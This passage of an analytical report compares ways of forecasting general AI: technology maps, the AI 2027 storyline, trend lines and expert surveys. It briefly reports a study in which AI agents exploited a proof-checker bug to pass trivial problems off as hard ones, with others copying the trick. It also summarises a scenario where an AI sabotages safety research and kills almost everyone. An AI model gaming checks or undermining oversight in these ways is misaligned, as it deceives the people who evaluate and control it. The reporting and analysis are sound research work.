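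It is harder to tell whether research as a whole has sped up. Sarma and colleagues point out that automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace, and that AI companies hold the most informative records. Researchers' own impressions are a poor substitute for those records. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own speed-up.

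A detailed map should probably divide C into the three ways that Genewein and colleagues describe for AI to improve AI: writing better code and designs, producing data and tools that later systems can learn from or use, and dividing work among specialised systems. A company whose models generate much of the training material for their successors is already partly using AI to improve AI, even if people still choose every experiment.

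Several later boxes depend on how much of the research AI does. If it does most of it, new architectures and cheaper training could follow one another quickly, but chip factories would still take years to build, no matter who designs the chips. A map should therefore give software and hardware improvements separate loops.

### Whether general ability appears in one system or many

Fletcher and Khan think general AI is more likely to come from a "system of systems" than from a single model crossing a threshold, which is the usual picture. In such a system, models, memory, software tools and the institutions that oversee them work together. Genewein and colleagues take a similar possibility seriously for superintelligence. Companies might organise AI agents deliberately, as in a fully automated firm, or a capable collective might emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services.

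Much depends here on whether general AI is defined as a single system. Nilsson's employment test rules out a collection of specialized systems. In Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey, the median forecast for one system that can do 90 percent of paid tasks was about seven years later than for several systems that can do so together.

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had spent 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A single agent would have needed about 100 years to work the same total hours. This is evidence that working in parallel helps, but not that groups have a new kind of ability that single agents lack. Genewein and colleagues say that today's collectives often gain from parallel work rather than specialisation, and that nobody knows how much a group of near-identical models can add to what each could do alone.

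Groups also spread bad ideas. In a 2026 study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in a person.

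If general ability comes from groups of agents, the map needs boxes for how they communicate, check one another's work and decide which agents to trust. One agent might then do the month-long job (A) while another learns from its mistakes (B). This would make B easier to achieve but add coordination as a third requirement. It would also affect regulation, because a government that inspected only models above a certain size could miss a capable group of smaller ones.

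### Whether brain emulation matters

Whole brain emulation is the best-known route that doesn't start from machine learning. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the original roadmap after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. *Brain emulation roadmap*, a page on the Alignment Forum, lists experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology among those invited.

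*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the roadmap's latest successor. The report divides the problem into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it connected to a body. It reserves "emulation" for a model that works by the same internal causes as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out.

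Mapping the neurons in a nervous system has become much cheaper. The first complete wiring diagram, of a tiny worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a budget threshold of $100 billion for a human brain, or roughly $1 per neuron. If the trend continues, the cost will fall to that level by about 2030, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that mammals' neurons are large, complicated and slow to check.

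Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring, because the map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds or how its connections change. No method has yet recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

The most popular demonstrations of 2026 are weak evidence of progress. After researchers released a map of the male fruit fly's nervous system in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that the fly in one video had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that lifelike movement can be misleading. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body, trained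 an artificial network to link the two, and got very realistic walking.

A better test compares the model's internal activity with a real animal's. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a virtual fly whose builders linked nerve cells to each of its 96 leg muscles. When the virtual fly turned, some of its simulated neurons behaved much like those of a living fly. This is progress towards understanding how a fly walks, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

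Most people who have studied the question expect emulation to arrive late. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that emulation is very unlikely to come before general AI and would probably take at least a year even with superintelligent help. Someone would still have to prepare tissue, test the method on mice and scan a human brain. Many current brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed, and an emulation built that way would lack B because it couldn't form lasting memories.

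The brain emulation route also overlaps with machine learning. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the traced neurons by hand another $7–21 billion. Better AI could remove most of the checking cost. The LessWrong post estimates that each human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

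Emulation still belongs on the map, but its most important arrow probably runs from general AI to emulation. An arrow from emulation to general AI would matter mainly if machine learning stalled for decades. The LessWrong post assumes that it won't, so someone who expects a long stall has good reason to give emulation more weight.

### How the present route came to dominate

Fletcher and Khan work backwards from today's AI products to trace which decisions and resources made each one possible. They look for "leverage nodes", which are small choices with large later effects, and find that many of the most important ones were business decisions.

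One point where the routes divided was OpenAI's decision in 2020 to offer its model GPT-3 through an online service instead of releasing the model itself. That let OpenAI charge for access and block misuse, and it prompted outsiders such as EleutherAI to build open alternatives. Another was the alliance between AI developers and cloud companies, beginning with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. Fletcher and Khan also include the safety documents that companies publish with new models, because these help define what counts as an acceptable release.

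Other projects stalled or were absorbed by larger companies. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to spend four years studying how to control highly capable AI, but dissolved it within a year. Google had a conversational system, LaMDA, in 2021 but chose not to release it widely. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google that year to found Character.AI and returned in 2024 when Google made a deal with the company. Fletcher and Khan conclude that alternatives succeeded when they suited a commercial opportunity, stalled when they needed long-term protection, and failed or were absorbed when competitors could copy what made them distinctive.

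Another map shows a network of about 60 people and 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre. Researchers often moved between a few companies and took their methods with them. If several companies use similar designs because they hired from the same teams, the similarity is weak evidence that no other design would work.

A reconstruction from public sources has serious limits because AI companies disclose only part of what they do, and failed projects leave fewer records than successful products. Fletcher and Khan helpfully label many of their explanations as hypotheses, but some of their claims about what might have happened are doubtful. For example, they suggest that Anthropic would probably not exist if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, but they also report that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and set up the company by February of that year.

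### Shared bottlenecks

| Route | Needs it shares with other routes | Needs of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of present systems | Chips, power, training data, tests of ability | Continued gains from greater size |
| A new architecture | Chips for experiments, tests of ability | An idea nobody has had yet |
| AI that does AI research | Chips for researchers and experiments, power, tests of ability | Improvements that make further improvements easier |
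| Many systems together | Chips, power, tests of ability | Coordination and trust between agents |
| Brain emulation | Chips, power | Brain scans, and rules for how neurons change |

Chips and power are the clearest shared needs. A new architecture might need far less of both, but researchers would probably still need many chips to find it. Data needs differ by route, so a shortage of one kind need not affect them all. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. That would slow the training of larger models unless synthetic data could replace the text, but it wouldn't affect brain scanning. A map should therefore have separate boxes for text, records of agents' work and brain data.

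The need for good tests of ability is easy to overlook. Developers improve AI by measuring it and keeping what works, so a bad test leads them in the wrong direction. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody knows how to measure general ability above the human level, and that using AI to improve AI could stall or degenerate without a good measure. The agents that exploited the proof checker show that AI can take advantage of a flaw in a test.

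Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that AI agents also need surroundings that respond reliably and let them check results. If each step of a six-step purchase works 90 percent of the time and the agent can't retry, the purchase succeeds only 53 percent of the time. If the agent can detect each failure and retry once, the success rate rises to 94 percent, so being able to check may matter more than getting every step right. Ding and Wang think commercial supply networks are especially good for training agents because payments and deliveries can be verified. Both work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

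The five routes have needs in common, so they are less independent than their separate lines on a map suggest. A long shortage of chips would delay every route, even if a funder supported all five to guard against the failure of one. In each run of a simulation, the forecaster should pick one date when enough chips become available and use it for all the routes, because separate dates would make an early arrival of AGI look too likely.

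Progress on one route can also slow another, because the routes compete for the same chips. A company that uses more chips to run agents has fewer for training a larger model. Genewein and colleagues expect that researchers might put more effort into new architectures if larger models stopped improving, so one route's failure could bring another forward. A map that showed only the chips the routes share would miss this connection.

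## Maps compared with single-trajectory forecasts

A single-trajectory forecast follows one course of events or one trend line, sometimes with a spread of dates around it. For general AI, the main kinds are storylines such as AI 2027, trend lines through past measurements, and survey medians. A planner can compare these forecasts with technology maps by what their authors claim, whether anyone can score them, what resources they require and which decisions they help with.

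| | What its authors claim | How to score it | Cost | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Storyline** | Events could plausibly happen in this order, at about these dates | Compare each dated event with what happened | Months of work by several people | Rehearsing a response to one course of events |
| **Trend line** | A measured quantity will keep changing at the same rate | Compare the next measurement with the line | Low, if the data are public | Plans for the next year or two |
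| **Survey median** | Experts as a group give an even chance by this date | Wait, or check the survey's near-term questions | About an hour per expert | Judging how urgent experts think the matter is |
| **Technology map** | These technologies are needed, and these sets of them are enough | See whether general AI arrives by a route on the map | About 40 working days for a workshop | Choosing which routes to fund, monitor or block |

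### One story with a late fork

Eli Lifland, who wrote AI 2027 with four others, retells its story in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). In the scenario, AI comes close to doing all the programming at a leading American company in early 2027. China steals the company's model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. AI then takes over AI research, and within about a year it goes from automating programming to superintelligence. The company notices signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

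The story splits into two endings at that vote. In one, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI and keeps control.

Both endings share the same technology and almost the same dates. A reader who doubts that present methods can automate AI research would disagree with the story long before the fork, and the story has no branch for that view. On a map of the routes, disagreements about technology would come first and the vote near the end.

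Lifland says the authors wrote a second ending partly to show which decisions would separate success from failure, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a version in which the world slowed down for much longer, but they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. That failure is useful because a map could include a box labelled "long international pause" without anyone noticing how hard it would be to get there.

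Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, but also that the scenario is one of many possible futures. They chose 2027 for the title because they considered it the most likely single year. In a footnote, they give median dates for AGI that range from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecaster thinks AGI might take decades. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

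The story also took a lot of work to write and would have taken a lot to revise. Lifland says he drafted the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and that three people eventually worked on it full time. Even a total of 20 months of work would be about ten times the 40 days a mapping workshop takes, although the team also did a good deal of supporting research. Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 before they published. On a map with dates, that change would take a few new numbers, but moving the story's events by a year would have meant rewriting much of it, so they left the dates alone.

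### The argument from multiplied steps

A story with ten steps, each 90 percent likely, has about a 35 percent chance of happening as written. If each step is 95 percent likely, the chance is about 60 percent. Some steps in AI 2027 are much less likely than that. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AI develops perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. If one of the ten steps is 15 percent likely and the other nine are 90 percent likely, the chance of the whole story falls to about 6 percent.

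Readers tend to judge a more detailed story more likely, because detail makes it easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group, mostly professional analysts, for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, 0.47 percent against 0.14 percent, even though an invasion and a break in relations together can't be more likely than a break alone.

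Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of the whole story, which may be much lower than the chance of its conclusion. Suppose that only four of the ten steps are needed for general AI and the other six are details, such as a theft by a particular country. The chance that all four happen is 66 percent. If a separate route has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of general AI rises to 76 percent. A critic who gives the whole story a 35 percent chance and a defender who gives general AI a 76 percent chance could therefore agree about the probability of every step.

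Readers can't do this calculation from a storyline, because it lacks the "all needed" and "any one is enough" marks that show which steps on a technology map are necessary. In AI 2027, for example, AI could presumably automate research whether or not China stole a model. The theft mainly affects the later decision about slowing down, so doubting that it would happen is not a reason to reject the date for superintelligence.

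Lifland describes another difficulty with telling a single story. Suppose each month has a 3 percent chance of some shocking event. An author who always writes the most likely month will write two years without a shock, even though the chance of at least one in that time is 52 percent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more strange events, but each one would have given critics something improbable to point at. A computer simulation of a map avoids this choice because it can include the shock in some runs and leave it out of others.

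Defenders of storylines reply that an improbable story can still be useful. A hospital that rehearses for a train crash at a particular station doesn't expect that crash, but its staff learn whether they have enough ambulances. Lifland also hoped that a story would reach many readers who would never finish an abstract argument.

Events can prove a single-trajectory forecast wrong more easily than a map without dates. If a technology on such a map hasn't appeared by 2040, the map's makers can say it is still on the way. They could be shown wrong only if general AI arrived without something they had marked as necessary, or failed to arrive when a route was complete, and either might take decades to find out. AI 2027 includes predictions that anyone could check within months of its publication.

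### How AI 2027 has held up

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, has graded its own predictions twice. It published the first results in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and the second in August. The last revenue comparison below comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
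|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
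| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | There was no sign of this by August |
| The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | They were about 7 months behind |

To summarise such results, the AI Futures Project calculates the pace of real progress relative to the story. Its overall figure for 2025 was 65 percent, which means that something that takes 100 days in the story takes about 154 in reality. The project averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight would have produced a figure of 75 percent. For the length of programming task that AI can complete, the pace was either 66 or 104 percent, because the graph published with the story contained an error and didn't match the authors' own model.

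In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It called the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", "very on-point" and the section on China's awakening a miss.

This is a good record for such a detailed story. Outside forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality, although it had felt far-fetched to them at the time.

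But the predictions graded so far cover the more ordinary part of the story, in which AI gets better at programming and companies earn more. The theft of the model, AI's takeover of research and the vote all come in 2027. An author could be right about 2025 and 2026 by extending existing trends and still be wrong about everything after.

Measuring pace also makes it hard to recognise failure. If an event comes late, the pace falls, but the story can still count as on course at 65 percent of the predicted pace, or at 40. The project says that forecasters should first check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but leaves that to their judgement. A stricter test would set in advance a pace below which the authors would abandon the story.

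AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress five months ahead of the story's schedule. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

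The main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave this less than a 4 percent chance. But METR also said that it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At the low end, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and the five-month lead would probably disappear.

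It is better to change a forecast when the evidence changes than to defend it, but a government that had planned around the authors' dates would have relaxed in December 2025 and been in a hurry by the following November. The authors revised the timing each time but kept the same basic route, in which AI automates programming and then research.

### What trend lines get right

Studies of older technologies support extrapolation when there is a steady trend to extrapolate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of past forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when something would happen, while expert forecasts had the best record on whether it would happen.

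Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues reached a similar result in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). They compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from formulas based on past costs were more accurate overall than experts' forecasts, but both kinds underestimated progress for almost every technology.

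These findings suggest that experts can help decide which boxes belong on a map, while trend lines can date the boxes that have a measurable history. But nobody has a single measure of progress towards general AI comparable to the price of a solar panel, which has meant much the same thing for decades.

The best-known successful trend forecast in AI is about chess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People remember the forecast because it was right, but it looked only two years ahead, and chess has an unusually good measure because ratings come from games with clear winners.

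The choice of which quantity to extrapolate matters as much as the trend line fitted to it. For years, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew quickly. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess, which it stressed was very unsure, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If that is right, a forecaster who measured ability by the size of the largest run would have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped, because AI kept improving during that year.

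Forecasts based on task length have been more accurate, but recent progress has been faster than they predicted. In April 2026 the best AI had an 80 percent success rate on programming tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If that length doubled every seven months, as in METR's earlier trend, it would reach about three hours and 25 minutes by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes in METR's results on 8 May.

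### When the line bends

Pretraining loss is a harder test for trend lines. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so a lower number is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

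Extended from February to November, the old line gives a fall of about 0.017, while the new line gives 0.117. The break is less certain than those figures make it look, because few of the 13 models fall on the steeper line and METR placed the bend after seeing the data. An outsider could not have made the forecast because OpenAI had not yet published the numbers.

A planner needs to know whether the faster rate will last, and that depends on its cause. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If the faster rate instead comes from AI doing much more of the research, the loss could keep falling just as quickly, or even faster.

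On the four-box map, the second explanation would be evidence of progress towards C (AI that runs AI research), while the first would provide very little evidence about C. The same graph supports two different forecasts. A map can't show which is right, but it does show that the next step is to find out how much research AI is doing at OpenAI, which would help much more than estimating the slope more precisely.

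*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report by Techkoll, says that two indexes of AI capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic points to a more basic limitation, which is that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

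Combining companies' results into one trend can mislead as well. In a 2026 entry on the page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist looks at one of the capability indexes company by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Someone who looked only at the best model from any company might think that the whole industry had sped up twice and expect a third speedup. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies adopted the same training method at different times.

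### What a survey median leaves out

Median forecasts can change quickly. In the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast for the full automation of labour moved by 48 years, and that rewording the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

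If people have already accounted for the available evidence, one year of news should rarely move their forecast by 13 years. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and was probably responsible for much of the change. But the median doesn't show whether respondents now thought larger language models were enough for general AI, or only that more investment would speed up every route.

Researchers have also been badly wrong about particular achievements. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that.

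The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, conducted between April and May 2026. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey counts AGI as achieved when more than half the panel agrees that a commercial AI system does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

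Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40 percent, and their 75 percent chance by 2065 falls to about 60 percent. A straight line between these two points puts an even chance at about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate questions, but a reader who sees only "2050" probably places the experts' even-chance date about seven years too early.

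The panel's near-term forecasts can already be checked. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. That is almost exactly what you would get if task length doubled every seven months, and Mythos had nearly reached it before the survey closed. The experts may not have extrapolated from the trend, but their forecast was no better than one that did.

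Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a 2025 survey whose respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year. The actual score was 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Todd compares several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of Todd's own forecasts also failed, including those for mathematics. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. He says that in early 2025 he often forecast a midpoint between an older, slower trend and a newer,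 faster one, but the faster one continued.

This comparison favours whoever expected the fastest progress, because progress sped up. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to be optimistic in any period, and their forecasts would have scored badly in a slower one. Eighteen months of accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that they have a better method.

### How forecasters rated the methods

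In the 2020 Delphi study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts to rate the importance and feasibility of forecasting methods from 1 to 5. None of the methods below got a rating from all 12 participants.

| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Delphi studies | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
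| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Simulations and role-playing games | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| *Average of all methods* | *3.64* | *3.88* |

Scenario analysis was rated slightly below average for importance and slightly above average for feasibility. Only nine people rated the importance of scenario analysis and six that of extrapolation, so a half-point difference between the two could easily be chance. Most of the 32 people invited came from economics or forecasting, and only two were chosen for their experience with workshops or scenario planning.

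The experts also rated research questions for importance and feasibility. Finding the most plausible paths to various kinds of transformative AI, which is what mapmakers try to do, scored 4.2 for importance but only 2.83 for feasibility, well below the average of 3.35. The question they rated most important, at 4.62, was how to check forecasts of AI progress against events.

These ratings support judgmental distillation mapping, which combines trends with expert judgement, more than they support a workshop map without numbers. But the experts rated the general idea of combining methods, not Gruetzemacher's version of it, and the study did not measure whether the highly rated methods gave more accurate forecasts.

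### A storyline as one path through a map

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios and stop trying to settle on a single date for the arrival of general AI. They compare general AI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend that planners choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and are ones the government is unprepared for.

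The comparison works for cheap preparations, such as deciding who would be in charge, but less well for expensive ones. A government can't build defences against every plausible future, so it still has to compare their probabilities, at least roughly, when it divides its budget.

Sarma and colleagues also advise matching each kind of action to its own evidence. Safety measures should depend on what AI can do, and help for workers can depend on what happens to jobs, while investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts. They want governments to name events that would make them reconsider their plans. Two of their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. On the four-box map, the first is close to A (month-long work) and the second is a step towards C.

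A team can combine all these methods by starting with the map. It can use trend lines to estimate dates for technologies with a measurable history, such as A, and ask forecasters to estimate dates for the nearest of the others. It can then choose a few paths through the map and write each as a story, adding the people, companies and governments that the boxes leave out.

AI 2027 would be one such path. It runs from better programming agents to automated research and then to general AI and beyond, so it follows the route through C on the four-box map. With the invented dates, that route finishes first in two thirds of the simulated futures. A team that wrote only this story would have no story for the other third. In a second story, AI that keeps learning (B) could come first. Companies would use AI systems that learn each job as an employee does, and general AI would spread through ordinary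 offices before any AI company had automated its own research. A regulator who had prepared only for the first story might be watching the wrong companies.

Writing the stories can also improve the map. If nobody can think of a believable way for one box to lead to the next, the arrow between them may be wrong or another box may be missing. AI 2027 reports this difficulty with a long slowdown.

| Situation | Start with | Then add |
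|---|---|---|
| A company plans a year or two ahead and has a steady measure | A trend line | The events most likely to bend it |
| A ministry wants to know how much experts disagree | A survey, with the full spread of answers | A question about which route each expert expects |
| Officials need to practise for a crisis | A storyline | A second storyline that follows another route |
| A funder has to choose between lines of research | A technology map | Dates for the nearest technologies |
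| A government wants to know what blocking a route would achieve | A map with dates | Forecasts that assume the policy is in place |
| The decision would be the same for every route and date | No forecast | Nothing: the money is better spent on the decision itself |

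## Testing a map and keeping it up to date

A map of the routes to general AI can look convincing even when it is wrong, but readers can test it before general AI arrives. They can ask what event would remove each box or arrow, compare the map with one from an independent group, and check whether older maps included what happened next.

### What would remove a box or an arrow

In the invented map, general AI (G) requires either C (AI that runs AI research) or both A (reliable month-long work) and B (learning that persists after deployment). The map's makers could write down in advance what would prove each part wrong.

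| Part of the map | Event that would remove it |
|---|---|
| The first route needs B | A system that can't keep new skills still does most cognitive work as well as people |
| A and B together are enough | A system has both and still fails at much ordinary office work |
| C alone is enough | AI runs all of a company's research for five years, and the company still has no general AI |
| An arrow from A to C, if the group adds one | AI runs research by dividing it into short tasks, but fails at month-long ones |

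The third row needs the number of years because the makers could otherwise always ask for another year. The event must also be visible to someone other than the makers, which is a problem for C because outsiders may not know how much of a company's research AI is doing. If nobody can think of an event that would remove a box, the box is probably part of the definition of general AI and doesn't belong among the causes.

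### Whether a second group draws the same map

Two groups given the same instructions will rarely use the same names or level of detail, so it is more useful to compare the routes and bottlenecks on their maps. The groups may still agree if one draws a step as a single box and the other draws it as five, but they disagree if only one has a route that avoids that step. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because both groups may have read the same papers.

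Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for general AI. The nearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin and colleagues asked two groups how much they would learn from each of 13 possible events about the risk that AI causes human extinction. One group was eight superforecasters who thought the risk was very small, and the other was 11 experts who were worried about it. Three events were in both groups' top six, close to the average of 2.8 expected by chance. The groups also differed in profession, and each expert rated only some of the events, so groups that were more alike might agree more.

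An organiser can't easily stand in for the second group. Five people who knew the experts' views well tried to pick the events that the experts would find most informative. For events up to 2030, their rankings tended to be the opposite of the experts', and an event drawn at random from the rejected half came second.

### Scoring a map from 2015

A fair test of an old map needs a document from the time, because neither a person who knows about ChatGPT nor a language model trained on recent text can draw a 2015 map as if ChatGPT had never appeared. A good candidate is the roadmap that Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni first released in November 2015 and published in print in 2016. In their plan, a scripted teacher trains a machine that starts with no knowledge.

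| What happened with language models | What the roadmap contained |
|---|---|
| People give AI systems instructions in ordinary language | The same idea, as a central requirement |
| Models pick up new tasks from a few examples | Learning how to learn, as a goal |
| Companies use rewards to train models on tasks | Rewards from the start, whereas companies added them after training on text |
| Models learn mostly by predicting the next word in a huge body of human writing | A simulated world with a scripted teacher instead |
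| Lasting memory is still only partly solved | Long-term memory, as an unsolved need |

The roadmap did well on abilities but badly on the route. It could not have included the transformer, which dates from 2017, but next-word prediction was already known, and Mikolov had done influential work on neural networks that predict the next word. The roadmap lacked an arrow from this technique to general ability, so a funder who relied on the roadmap might have paid for simulated kindergartens instead.

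The mistake was also hard to see at the time. In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Paradice still judged the 2015 plan "relatively valid", even though they described new language models that could handle elementary reading comprehension and write impressively on common topics without being tuned for those tasks.

A technology tree from 2020 did better, according to its designers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, in which players develop AI along a fixed tree. The online version had one branch for language and models of the world, and another for learning by reward in increasingly complex surroundings. To make players think, the designers had AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and by 2024 they found that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate.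 However, they published no score, and language models were already improving quickly when they designed the tree. The game also gave small start-ups no continuing role, although the designers say such companies led the most innovative work.

Anyone scoring an old map should count the boxes that turned out to be unnecessary as well as the developments it missed. A map of every idea in the field would have included whatever happened next, but it would not have helped people choose between ideas.

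### How to revise a map

Gruetzemacher lists easy updating as an advantage of scenario networks, since people can add, remove or move scenarios when they learn something new. To revise a network, they mark the scenarios that have happened, delete routes that are no longer possible, add unexpected developments, and then redo the calculations.

Suppose the makers of the four-box map review it at the start of 2029. The invented dates make each missing technology equally likely to arrive at any time before the start of 2035. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

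| What the makers have learned | Average date of G | Chance of G by the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the technologies exists yet | 2031.5 | 41% |
| A has just arrived, so G now needs only B or C | 2031.0 | 56% |
| Governments have blocked C for good, which leaves only B | 2032.0 | 33% |
| Very good saved notes (D), which might arrive at any time before 2035, could replace B | 2031.0 | 56% |

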